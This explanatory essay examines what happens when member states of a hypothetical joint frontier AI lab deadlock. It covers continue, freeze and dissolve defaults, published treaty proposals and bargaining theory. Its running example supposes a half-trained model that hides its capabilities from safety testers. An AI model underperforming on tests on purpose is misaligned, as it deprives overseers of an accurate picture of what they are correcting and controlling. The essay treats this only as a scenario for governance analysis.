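# Deadlock and default outcomes when the member states of a joint AI lab disagree

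## What is a deadlock in a joint AI lab, and what can follow from it?

A joint AI lab is a project that several governments fund and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its members would have to agree on what to build, how fast, and who may use the result, and sometimes they would fail. A deadlock occurs when the members need a decision but no option can get the votes their rules require. The default outcome is what happens then. The lab may carry on, stop or break up, either because its founding charter provides for that or because someone with access to the machines acts on their own.

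International organisations and jointly owned companies have long faced deadlocks. An AI lab is unusual because of its training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. A run often lasts weeks or months, and once engineers have started it, it continues without any further vote. Delegates who have not yet decided whether to stop it are therefore letting it continue.

No joint AI lab is running as of December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The founders still have to set up its legal entity, and it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027,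 according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Other joint labs exist only on paper. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool their computing power, researchers and data without the United States or China. Much of their argument is about cost: they project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and they doubt that any one of these countries could keep up alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a lab built around the United States and its allies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.)

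A deadlock between the United States and China inside a joint AI lab is hypothetical, because no such lab exists and neither government has agreed to build one. The two countries, which hold about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing power by Abecassis and colleagues' figures, have agreed to talk. Their governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, in the same week that President Trump told the United Nations that the US rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later they agreed to continue the dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though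 neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, three states, A, B and C, found a joint AI lab with equal shares and a charter that requires a unanimous vote for any decision about training. All three vote for a 90-day training run. On day 45, a scheduled safety test shows that the half-trained model sometimes hides its capabilities from testers. A and B want to continue. They think the result is hard to interpret at this stage, and that the lab can test the finished model again before anybody uses it. C wants to stop until the researchers can explain the result. After two days of talks, no state has changed its position.

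If the run costs as much as Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading run in 2027, and spending is even, the three states will have spent $1.4 billion by day 45. Each further day will cost them about $31 million. Stopping would not waste the $1.4 billion, because training software regularly saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and engineers can resume from the latest one. But a pause would delay the run, and the states would still have to pay for idle machines and waiting staff.

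Timing matters as much as money. The training run has 45 days left. If the members' dispute procedure takes two months and the machines stay on in the meantime, C will get its hearing about two weeks after the model is finished.

### Disagreement, deadlock and default outcome

On day 45 the three states disagree, but whether they are deadlocked depends on their voting rule. Under a simple majority, C would lose by two votes to one and the lab would have a decision. Under unanimity, the lab would be deadlocked, because "go on" has two votes, "stop" has one, and either would need all three.

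A deadlock also requires a decision that the members themselves must make. If the charter let the lab's director decide about runs already under way, C could complain, but the director would choose. A deadlock can occur without anyone voting against anything. C's delegate might stay away, leaving the meeting without a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote).

One way to make deadlocks rarer is to require fewer votes to pass a proposal. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) on a Franco-German plan for a European frontier lab, advises the lab's founders to move away from consensus, a rule under which any objection blocks a proposal. That would help in the running example, at least from A and B's point of view. But any threshold above a simple majority can still leave both sides short, and a simple majority vote can tie when there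 is an even number of equal votes. The members therefore still need to know what happens when a vote fails.

Under a unanimity rule, the outcome of a deadlock depends on whether the charter requires a unanimous vote to stop the run or to continue it. Suppose the vote before day 1 approved the run through to day 90, and the charter requires unanimity to interrupt it. The run then continues if the states disagree, as A and B want. If instead the approval expired with the day-45 test, and the charter requires a new unanimous vote to go on, the run stops, as C wants. The states, their opinions and the voting rule are the same in both cases. A drafter who writes only that "decisions on training require unanimity" has not specified whether the run continues or stops in a deadlock, which is the point that matters most in a crisis.

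### Why a charter without a default still has one

If the charter doesn't cover deadlock, what happens on day 46 will depend on who controls the machines, the money and the staff.

The outcome of a deadlock depends partly on where the data centre is. If it is in A, under A's police and on A's power grid, the run will most likely continue despite C's protests. If it is in C, C's government can have the power cut off within the hour. The run would then stop, even if cutting the power breached the treaty and A and B eventually won a case over it.

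Forethought's proposal describes this kind of physical control in unusual detail. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder part of the key. Unlocking the weights would then take two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine in the draft treaty. Forethought proposes these measures specifically to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

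They would also affect what follows a deadlock, in different ways. If any one founder could use the kill switch alone, every member could force a stop whatever the vote, though Forethought does not specify whether one founder could act alone. Splitting the stored copies of the weights would do little about a training run already under way, because the machines have to hold the weights in usable form during the run, but it could restrict use of the finished model. In the running example, if unlocking the weights took all three states, C could not stop the run but could block use of the finished model. If it took any two, A and B could go ahead without C. These designs exist only on paper, and nobody has tested them against a host government with soldiers at the site and several months to work around a switch.

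A member that dislikes the lab's direction can also apply pressure more slowly, by paying late or not at all. At EFAI, both private partners and countries may have this kind of leverage. Its private founding partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have made a seed commitment of €800 million over five years. Its participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of processor time a year on public computing infrastructure, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Members that lend a lab computing power can threaten to withhold it, which they could not do if the lab owned its machines. How easily any one partner or country could hold back its share in a dispute will depend on the contracts.

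A deadlocked lab can also lose staff, because governments can recall researchers they have sent on secondment and researchers can resign. An engineer who thinks the day-45 test is alarming may refuse to keep the run going, and one who thinks it is a false alarm may leave for a company that is still training. Governments would still have a say even if experts controlled the daily work. CFG's proposal for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, would have two independent expert boards guide the lab, but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

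### Continue, freeze or dissolve

A deadlock can have three kinds of default outcome. If the default is to *continue*, the lab carries on with what its members last approved. In a *freeze*, specified activities stop until the members agree to resume them. In a *dissolution*, the venture ends, and the members divide its assets, sell them, lock them away or destroy them.

Each of these words is vague until the members list the activities it covers. In the running example, they would have to answer at least these questions.

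| Activity | Continue | Freeze | Dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training run | To day 90, or only to the next safety test? | Pause at a checkpoint, or abandon the run? | Who keeps the half-trained model? |
| Next training run | Does the old approval cover a larger run? | May staff prepare data and code for it? | May each state start its own? |
| Deployment (putting a model to use) | May the lab release new models, or only maintain old ones? | Do existing users lose access? | Who serves the existing users? |
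| Security | Does the budget rise with the threat? | Who pays the guards while income stops? | Who guards the weights until the members have divided the assets? |
| Salaries | At last year's level? | Full pay for idle researchers, and for how long? | May a rival lab hire them the next day? |

"Freeze" is the most ambiguous of the three. If it covered everything, it would stop the payroll and the guards too. The researchers would leave and the weights would be unguarded, which amounts to dissolving the lab without any of the arrangements for doing so. If it covered only the next training run, A and B would finish the current one and C would have gained nothing. C presumably has in mind something in between, where the current run pauses but the lab keeps paying people, protecting the checkpoint and testing the half-trained model. Running the model to study it is also a use of the model, so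 a strict enough freeze would forbid the tests that might settle the argument.

A "continue" rule may fail to keep the lab competitive during a dispute, even if that is its purpose. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will more than double each year between 2025 and 2028. A lab that continued on last year's budget could stay open and keep its staff busy, but within a year or two it might no longer be able to afford a training run at the frontier.

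Dissolving a joint AI lab is unusual because its main asset, the model weights, is a file that can be copied. Three states that break up a satellite company have to decide who gets the satellites, whereas members of an AI lab could each leave with a complete copy of the weights. C, which wanted training to stop, would then face two states free to continue without it. To prevent this, the charter would have to provide for locking the weights away or destroying them, and the members would need some way of knowing that nobody had kept a copy.

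A charter can also combine the families. For example, security and salaries might continue while the training run freezes, and the lab might be dissolved if the freeze lasted a year.

### Why members deadlock

In the example so far, C has voted to stop because it finds the safety test alarming. But C could cast the same vote for other reasons, and a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

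If C really disagrees with A and B about the risk, evidence can help. The lab could repeat the test, bring in outside experts, or agree in advance on a result that would satisfy everyone. Evidence may not be enough, since two governments can accept the same test result and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose instead that C cares about the division of benefits. It thinks A's companies will make most of the money from the finished model, and it has noticed that day 45 of an expensive run is a good time to ask for a larger share. C is then a holdout, a member that withholds its consent to extract a concession. A better offer might persuade C to consent, but more safety tests will not.

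Or C may distrust its partners. It could believe that the model is safe enough and its own share is fair, but still expect A to seize the data centre on day 91. Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are meant to address this fear, and C would want safeguards like these, as well as inspections. Promising C money would not help much, because C would have to trust A to pay.

Finally, the quarrel may have nothing to do with AI. For example, C might use its veto in the lab to retaliate against A's tariffs on C's steel. No rule about training runs will settle the tariff dispute, but one may limit the damage while diplomats work on it. This kind of spillover is plausible. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on chip exports were among President Xi's main requests in the same week as the first AI dialogue.

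A and B cannot tell which of these cases they are in. C will probably cite safety whatever its reasons, because safety is the most respectable of them, and its partners know this. Governments already voice this suspicion. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of the American export controls. C can also suspect A and B, who have $1.4 billion at stake and therefore a motive to discount the test result. A and B could try to learn C's reasons by offering it an independent repeat of the test. If the repeat found no problem and C still voted to stop, they might conclude that C had never cared about the test. They might also be wrong, because C could have honest doubts about whoever ran the repeat.

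## What do published proposals say happens when members cannot agree?

Nobody has yet tested a rule for deadlock over frontier AI. The proposed rules are in draft treaties and papers by researchers, most of whom were focused on other problems. Readers often have to infer what would happen after a failed vote from the provisions on voting shares, emergency powers and expiry dates.

### Who decides about training

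Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, would give members votes in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and later members could buy the remaining 23%.

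Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold on its own, so these decisions could not deadlock. Training runs appear to be among them, because starting or stopping a run is not on Forethought's list of "major decisions" that need more than a majority. In the running example, if A held 52% of the votes, it could continue the run past day 45 even if both B and C objected. B and C would have to rely on other means, such as the kill switches.

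Disagreement over two earlier choices could still delay training. The first is the choice of company to do the work, which is a major decision. The second is a "responsible scaling policy", which sets safety conditions for building more capable models. Members must agree on it by two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty does not specify whether a training run may begin if they never agree on a policy.

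The arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would give the United States even more control. Belfield describes a partnership of the US government, allied governments and companies, and considers three voting rules: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by funding. Belfield argues that all three risk gridlock or could let the allies outvote the United States. Belfield thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and only notify or consult its allies.

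An ally that disagreed could complain or leave. Leaving would be a real threat, since Belfield thinks the project needs allies' money, talent and chip industries, and would have to keep most of them "more or less on board". The project would decide on a new computing cluster and training run every one to two years, and an ally could refuse to pay for the next round. The ally would have less leverage over the current run, because the machines would already be running in the United States, under American guard.

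A group of mid-sized countries may have no member that can decide for the rest. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership of bridge powers to give appointed leaders "operational autonomy" under the oversight of the member states, which they hope will ensure "accountability without paralysis". They say that lengthy consensus processes hampered some earlier multinational projects. However, they leave the choice of voting rule to the founders and don't specify which decisions the leaders could take alone. So on day 45, the lab's director might be allowed to continue the run, or might have to ask three governments that disagree.

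### Who decides about using the model

Under Forethought's plan, agreement becomes harder to reach once a model exists, because deploying it and releasing its weights are both major decisions that need two thirds of the votes. If a vote to deploy fails, the model stays unused, but the lab can still train the next one. The lab could end up with several generations of models that its members cannot agree to use.

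The risk of such a deadlock depends on who votes. At the start, the founders might be the only equity holders. The United States would then have 52 of the 67 points (77.6%), more than the two thirds needed to approve a deployment alone. It would lose this power once non-founding countries held more than 11 voting points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. Companies could also buy equity, but only without votes. It is unclear whether countries in good standing would vote with their reserved 10 points.

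| Who votes | Total points | US share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders, plus countries that have bought all 23 points for sale | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these, plus countries in good standing | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

In the last case, the founders together would have 67 points, just above the 66.7 needed for two thirds. If a founder with even half a point dissented, the others would need votes from outside the group. In all three cases the United States could block a deployment, because the other members could not reach two thirds without it.

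Forethought's summary of the plan adds a second condition for major decisions, which is that at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. The United States would then need five other founders even at the start, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix to the same document omits this condition. Early votes on deployment can therefore deadlock under the summary, but not under the treaty text once the United States has decided how to vote.

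Forethought presents the document as work in progress, so the omission may be accidental. Without the second condition, Japan and the Netherlands would have almost no say over early deployments. The divided encryption keys might restore some of their power, if they are feasible.

Enforcement is also a major decision. If the members could not agree whether to punish a country for breaking the rules, that country would go unpunished.

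Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing. They expect that a partnership whose members have different strategic interests would find it hard to withhold its technology from everyone else. That depends on what happens by default when members disagree. If release needs a two-thirds vote, different interests make withholding easier, because the model stays unreleased whenever the members fail to agree.

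### When the old limit stays in force

The most explicit rule for a failed vote is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would restrict AI development rather than set up a joint lab. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Adrien Abecassis, who co-wrote the plan for bridge powers.) The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. Article III reads: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." The agreement has no end date, so the existing limits would stay in force.

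The main limit is a cap on computation in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion arithmetic steps) would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A run in this range would not start if the two countries disagreed about it, and the cap would stay the same if they disagreed about where to set it.

A run that has already started is a harder case. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, such as the hidden capabilities in the running example. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this veto power would let either country block the pause and keep the run going.

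Deadlock could also protect a country that was breaking the rules. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires a consensus of the Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whose independent monitoring the draft explicitly supports.

The draft does let the head of the technical body, the Director-General, change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days the change would need the Council's approval. Either country could refuse, and the old cap would then return. The Council also appoints the Director-General to four-year terms, but Article III does not provide for a stand-in if the two countries cannot agree on a successor.

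A deadlock would therefore preserve the old cap but prevent any lasting attempt to tighten it. This would matter because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so 10²⁴ operations can produce a better model over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests of AI models into one scale of capability, and uses it to estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year.

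At that rate, a fixed cap becomes 6 × 6 = 36 times looser in two years. A legal run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began. To keep the cap as strict as at the start, the Council would have to lower it to about 2.8 × 10²² operations, which is not far above the level at which monitoring begins.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the cap. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, starting from those used for DeepSeek-R1, a lab could match that model with a training run under the cap after about nine months.

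Sixfold a year is at the high end of the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues use three. After two years, a fixed cap would be worth 4 times as much at a rate of two and 9 times as much at a rate of three.

Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After a similar discovery, the Director-General could immediately lower the cap to a seventh of its previous level, but either country could restore the old cap a month later by refusing to approve the change.

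To address this problem, Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a buffer, and their draft restricts research into more efficient training. If the restrictions worked, the cap would weaken more slowly than these figures suggest, since they cover years when such research was legal. But Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue. The same vetoes that could block lowering the cap could also block extending the restrictions to a new line of research.

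A joint AI lab with a fixed limit on the size of its training runs would have the same difficulty. Members who wanted faster progress could get some just by refusing to lower the limit.

### When the limit expires

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also starts from a cap on training computation but recommends nearly the opposite default. Finke imagines a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, the agreement would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years.

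A member that wanted to train larger models would therefore benefit from a deadlock under Finke's plan, but would remain bound by the cap under Scher and colleagues' draft. Finke suggests that the plan could prevent a lone objector from blocking the next phase by naming in advance a subset of members whose agreement would be enough to proceed.

Finke leaves the conditions until later because they are hard to write, and older treaties offer little help. None of the eight cases Finke examined from arms control and environmental law, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, has criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

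Finke distinguishes seven types of "relaxation condition" (a condition for loosening the cap) and grades most of them on how accurately they track the real risk and how easily members can verify them. The grades are Finke's own judgements.

| Type of condition | What it would mean | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | The text offers no route, so all parties would have to consent | Medium | High |
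| Fixed time limit | The limit ends on a set date unless members vote to extend it | Low | High |
| Extraordinary events | A member may withdraw if events threaten its vital interests | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's readiness reach an agreed standard | High | Medium |
| Later specification | Members sign first and agree on the standard afterwards | Not graded | Not graded |
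| Absence of incidents | Existing AI systems cause no serious harm for some time | Medium | High |
| Global AI project | States create a joint development project | Medium | High |

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, but members could easily disagree about whether they had made enough. Three governments could draw different conclusions from the same safety research, as A, B and C do with the day-45 test. They are unlikely to disagree about whether a date has passed, but the date doesn't show whether training has become safer.

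The last condition in the table would make the creation of a joint AI lab a reason to loosen limits on AI. Finke points out that this creates a risk of holdouts. If the limits could end only after a particular state joined the project, that state would have considerable influence over how long they lasted.

Forethought's treaty has a deadline too, but it does not specify what happens if the members miss it. "Definitive arrangements" must replace the treaty's interim terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. If the members could not agree on new terms by the deadline, the interim terms might continue, and the United States would keep its 52%. Or the interim terms might lapse, which would end the members' promise not to train very large models without the project's approval. The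 members would then also have to settle who owned the existing models, since these belong to the project itself.

### When the lab must stop until it can show safety

Some earlier proposals would have made stopping the default. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international lab, the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would first build models about as capable as existing ones and prove them safe, and only then slowly move on to more capable models. Without such proof, it would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs". *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, also envisages innovation only after world leaders and AI experts have determined that it is safe and beneficial.

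Under this default, the run would stop until A and B showed that the half-trained model was safe, so C would not have to win a vote on day 45. But someone has to judge the proof. If the three states had to judge it unanimously, C could keep the run stopped for as long as it was unconvinced, or claimed to be.

A long stop could also weaken the rules for developers outside the lab. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations (the same figure Scher and colleagues chose two years later) and lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If the members were too divided to lower it, other developers could keep improving their models through legal runs while MAGIC stood idle.

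## How does the default outcome shape the bargaining?

Members who disagree will usually keep negotiating, and each will compare any offer with what it would get if the talks failed. The default outcome therefore influences the terms of a deal even if it never takes effect. Economists and political scientists have studied this influence for decades, mostly for budgets, taxes and farm subsidies. Much of their work applies to a joint AI lab, but it fits badly where members disagree about the danger itself.

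### How the default changes the deal

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates it in two parts. One is the set of deals open to two parties, with a number for what each deal is worth to each of them. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises

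(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without it. Each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. If either party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the formula favours deals that share the gains.

In an invented example, states A and C are a lab's only members. They could agree to finish the training run under stricter tests and share the proceeds. That deal is worth 100 points in total, which they can divide as they like. Nash's formula gives each state its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, plus half of what remains of the 100 points after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted.

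| Default outcome | No deal: A, C | Left to share | Deal: A, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60, 10 | 30 | 75, 25 |
| Freeze | 20, 40 | 40 | 40, 60 |
| Dissolution | 30, 0 | 70 | 65, 35 |

Changing the default from "continue" to "freeze" moves 35 points from A to C, even though the two states reach a deal in both cases and the lab never freezes.

C gets a larger share when the default is dissolution (35 points) than when it is "continue" (25 points), even though dissolution itself would leave C with nothing while A could restart on its own and get 30. The division depends on the gap between the two disagreement payoffs, which is 50 points in A's favor under "continue" but only 30 under dissolution. A member can therefore benefit from a default that would hurt it, provided that default would hurt the other member more.

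People seem to react to defaults less strongly than the formula predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had volunteers bargain over a sum of money with a series of opponents. The two sides had unequal disagreement payoffs, which both sides knew and which changed at random during the game. When these payoffs changed, the volunteers adjusted their bargains only about half as much as theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich could explain this with a simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets. If governments behaved the same way, switching the default from "continue" to "freeze" would shift the bargain by about 18 points instead of 35. But a government may care less about a rival state's share than a volunteer cares about a stranger's.

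### Why unanimity encourages holdouts

With three members, the voting rule also affects the bargaining. Suppose A, B and C could share 100 points but would get only 10 each without a deal. If all three must sign and C signs last, C could demand up to 80, because A and B would still get 10 each, as much as they would without a deal. If two signatures were enough, A and B could leave C out and split the 100 between themselves.

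Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared unanimity and majority rule in the laboratory. Individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity. Unanimity therefore caused delay both because more people had to agree and because each of them was more likely to reject an offer.

The voting rule also determines whether a good fallback is an advantage. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, modelled talks that might break down after any failed round. A member with a better fallback always gets more from the talks under unanimity, but may expect to get less under majority rule, because the others look for partners who will accept the least. In their experiments, people with better fallbacks likewise demanded more and received better offers under unanimity, but were more likely to be left out under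 majority rule, according to a summary by the University of Nottingham.

A default of "freeze" would therefore help C most if the lab also required unanimity. If two votes were enough, A would probably make its offer to B, which would lose more from a freeze and accept less.

### Who writes the proposal

Nash's formula treats the two parties alike. But in many organisations, one person or committee writes the proposals and everyone else can only accept or reject them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled such an "agenda setter", with American school budgets as one of their main examples. A school superintendent wants the largest budget that voters will pass. The voters choose between the superintendent's proposal and a fallback budget set by law.

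Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is v, the default is q, and the voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If q is below v, the voter will accept any proposal up to 2v − q, which is as far above the ideal as the default is below it.

In a joint AI lab, the setter might be a director who wants the largest possible training run. Suppose the deciding member would ideally spend $5 billion. If the default is $1 billion, the director can get 2 × 5 − 1 = $9 billion, which is as far above the member's ideal as the default is below it. If the default is $4 billion, the director can get only $6 billion. The lower, cautious-looking default lets the director spend $3 billion more because the member would rather overspend than see the budget fall to $1 billion.

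Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a law the US Congress was then considering, to make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen an agency whose work most legislators wanted to keep. A default above zero might control the agency's spending better.

A later change to Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. A district's fallback budget had depended on its spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year, and in many districts it was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

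The 1978 model covers a single vote, and the setter knows exactly what the voters want. But a lab's director could make new proposals after the first vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a setter who makes several proposals in a row. Each proposal that passes becomes the new default, and the default after the last vote is the policy that takes effect. They illustrate the setter's power with four policies and three voters. The table adapts their example, with the lab's members as the voters and its director as the setter.

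| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | W | X | Y | Z |
| A | Z | W | X | Y |
| B | X | Y | Z | W |
| C | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z, and all three members prefer Z to W. Yet with three majority votes, the director can get W:

1. The director proposes Y against Z. A and C foresee that if Y fails, the director will use the two remaining votes to reach X. If Y passes, the result will be W. Both prefer W to X, so they vote for Y, although it is A's least favourite plan.
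2. The director proposes X against Y, and A and C vote for it for the same reason.
3. The director proposes W against X, and A and C prefer W.

The setter gets their favourite policy in this example because the members can't commit to voting together against every proposal, not because the members are naive. Ali and colleagues show that the same happens in many other settings, including most cases where members can trade money or favours.

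Two features of a charter could prevent this. One is a veto, which under unanimity would let A keep Z by voting no three times. The other is the absence of a deadline. Earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite found that the setter has much less power if talks can go on indefinitely, but the end of a training run is a natural deadline. A founder who gives up unanimity to avoid holdouts should therefore look closely at who writes the proposals.

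### How old policies survive

A member can also benefit from a deadlock without proposing anything. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, neither advanced much nor fell apart. He compared the Community with West Germany, where the federal government and the states ran some programmes jointly. In both systems, the member governments took part directly in central decisions and had to agree unanimously or nearly so.

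Unanimity has different effects when an organisation is founded and afterwards. Governments that fail to agree on a new joint policy can go their own way, so each will sign only if the policy benefits it. Once they have a joint policy, it stays in force unless they all agree to change it. Even if the policy becomes outdated, the members cannot change it while a single government prefers it to the alternatives.

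The Community's farm policy followed this pattern. West Germany had insisted on high guaranteed prices to protect its own farmers. These prices led to huge surpluses, which the Community paid to buy, store and dispose of. West Germany was one of the main contributors to the Community's budget. By the time the German government realised how fast the costs would grow, it could not change the policy without everyone's consent.

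Scharpf calls this a trap because every member with the power to change the system prefers it to the alternatives within reach, even though the results are worse than a single government of the same size could achieve. Consent can also be expensive. The German federal government often had to buy the *Länder*'s support, and its share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

A fixed cap on training computation that becomes looser as algorithms improve would be one such policy. Scharpf also notes that members of such a system are "doubly vulnerable", because they may fail to act together after giving up the ability to act alone. That could happen to countries that promised to train frontier models only through a joint lab. Scharpf suggests, but does not test, that joint ventures and military alliances may fall into the same trap. He excludes groups that members can easily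 leave.

The terms agreed for one run may also become the starting point for the next, which could make members more reluctant to compromise. If C accepts a poor deal on day 45, A may treat it as the normal deal from then on. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus. If both players are flexible, they repeat the last division they reached.

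Pei proves that this need not lead to constant fights over precedent. If the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria (patterns of play that neither player gains by leaving) in which they split the surplus equally in almost every period. If past deals do not affect the default, nobody ever commits to demanding less than the whole surplus. Pei does not prove that players will settle on equal splits, and the result depends on their expecting to bargain many more times. A state that expects one training run to decide the whole race has less reason to be patient.

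### Waiting for the other side to give way

A bad default may not prevent delay, even if everyone wants to avoid it, because governments often endure outcomes that all of them dislike. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) examines why countries let debt and inflation grow for years when everybody knows that the policy must change. In its explanation, the parties agree that someone must pay higher taxes but disagree about who. Each waits for the other to concede, which economists call a war of attrition.

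Each side knows its own cost of waiting but not the other's. It holds out for another day as long as

chance that the other side gives in that day × gain if it does > cost of waiting that day

Suppose A loses 2 points each day a run is frozen and would gain 40 points by winning the argument. A should wait as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that C will give in that day, since 5% of 40 is 2. C makes the same calculation with its own numbers, so both can behave sensibly and still lose weeks.

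Alesina and Drazen's main example is France in the 1920s. In the autumn of 1922, the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. The conservatives wanted to raise indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and the socialists wanted to tax wealth, so both opposed the plan. Parliament did nothing for eighteen months while inflation rose and capital left the country. The programme that finally worked, in 1926, closely resembled one from 1924.

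In the model, delay grows when the losing side will bear a much larger share of the burden, and also when the parties adapt to the bad situation. If a joint lab keeps paying salaries and protecting the weights during a freeze, the freeze is easier to tolerate and so may last longer. The drafters of a charter would have to weigh that delay against the harm of a freeze so harsh that the staff leave.

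Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, compared the war of attrition model with the records of many countries. They found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, just after taking office, when they had large majorities, and when they faced fewer constraints. These findings fit the model, though other explanations would also predict reform in a crisis.

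A harsh default pushes both sides to settle quickly only if both fear it about equally. In the example with 100 points, dissolution would leave C with nothing and A with 30. A can therefore wait, and C will probably have to concede. If dissolution left both with nothing, neither could wait comfortably, and Nash's formula would give them 50 each.

Both sides must also believe that someone will carry out the default. Suppose the charter prescribes dissolution, but A and C think it has only a 20% chance of happening and otherwise expect the run to continue. A's disagreement payoff is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54, and C's is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. The deal becomes 73 to 27, almost the same as if the charter prescribed continuing the run. Such doubts would be reasonable if dissolution meant destroying model weights that cost billions of dollars.

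The talks can fail if the two states expect different defaults. If A is sure the run will continue, it expects 60 points without a deal. If C is sure the machines will stop, it expects 40. Together they expect 100, which is all a deal could give them, so neither sees anything to gain from one. At least one of them is wrong, and both would have gained from a deal under any single default in the table. A vague charter makes this mistake more likely.

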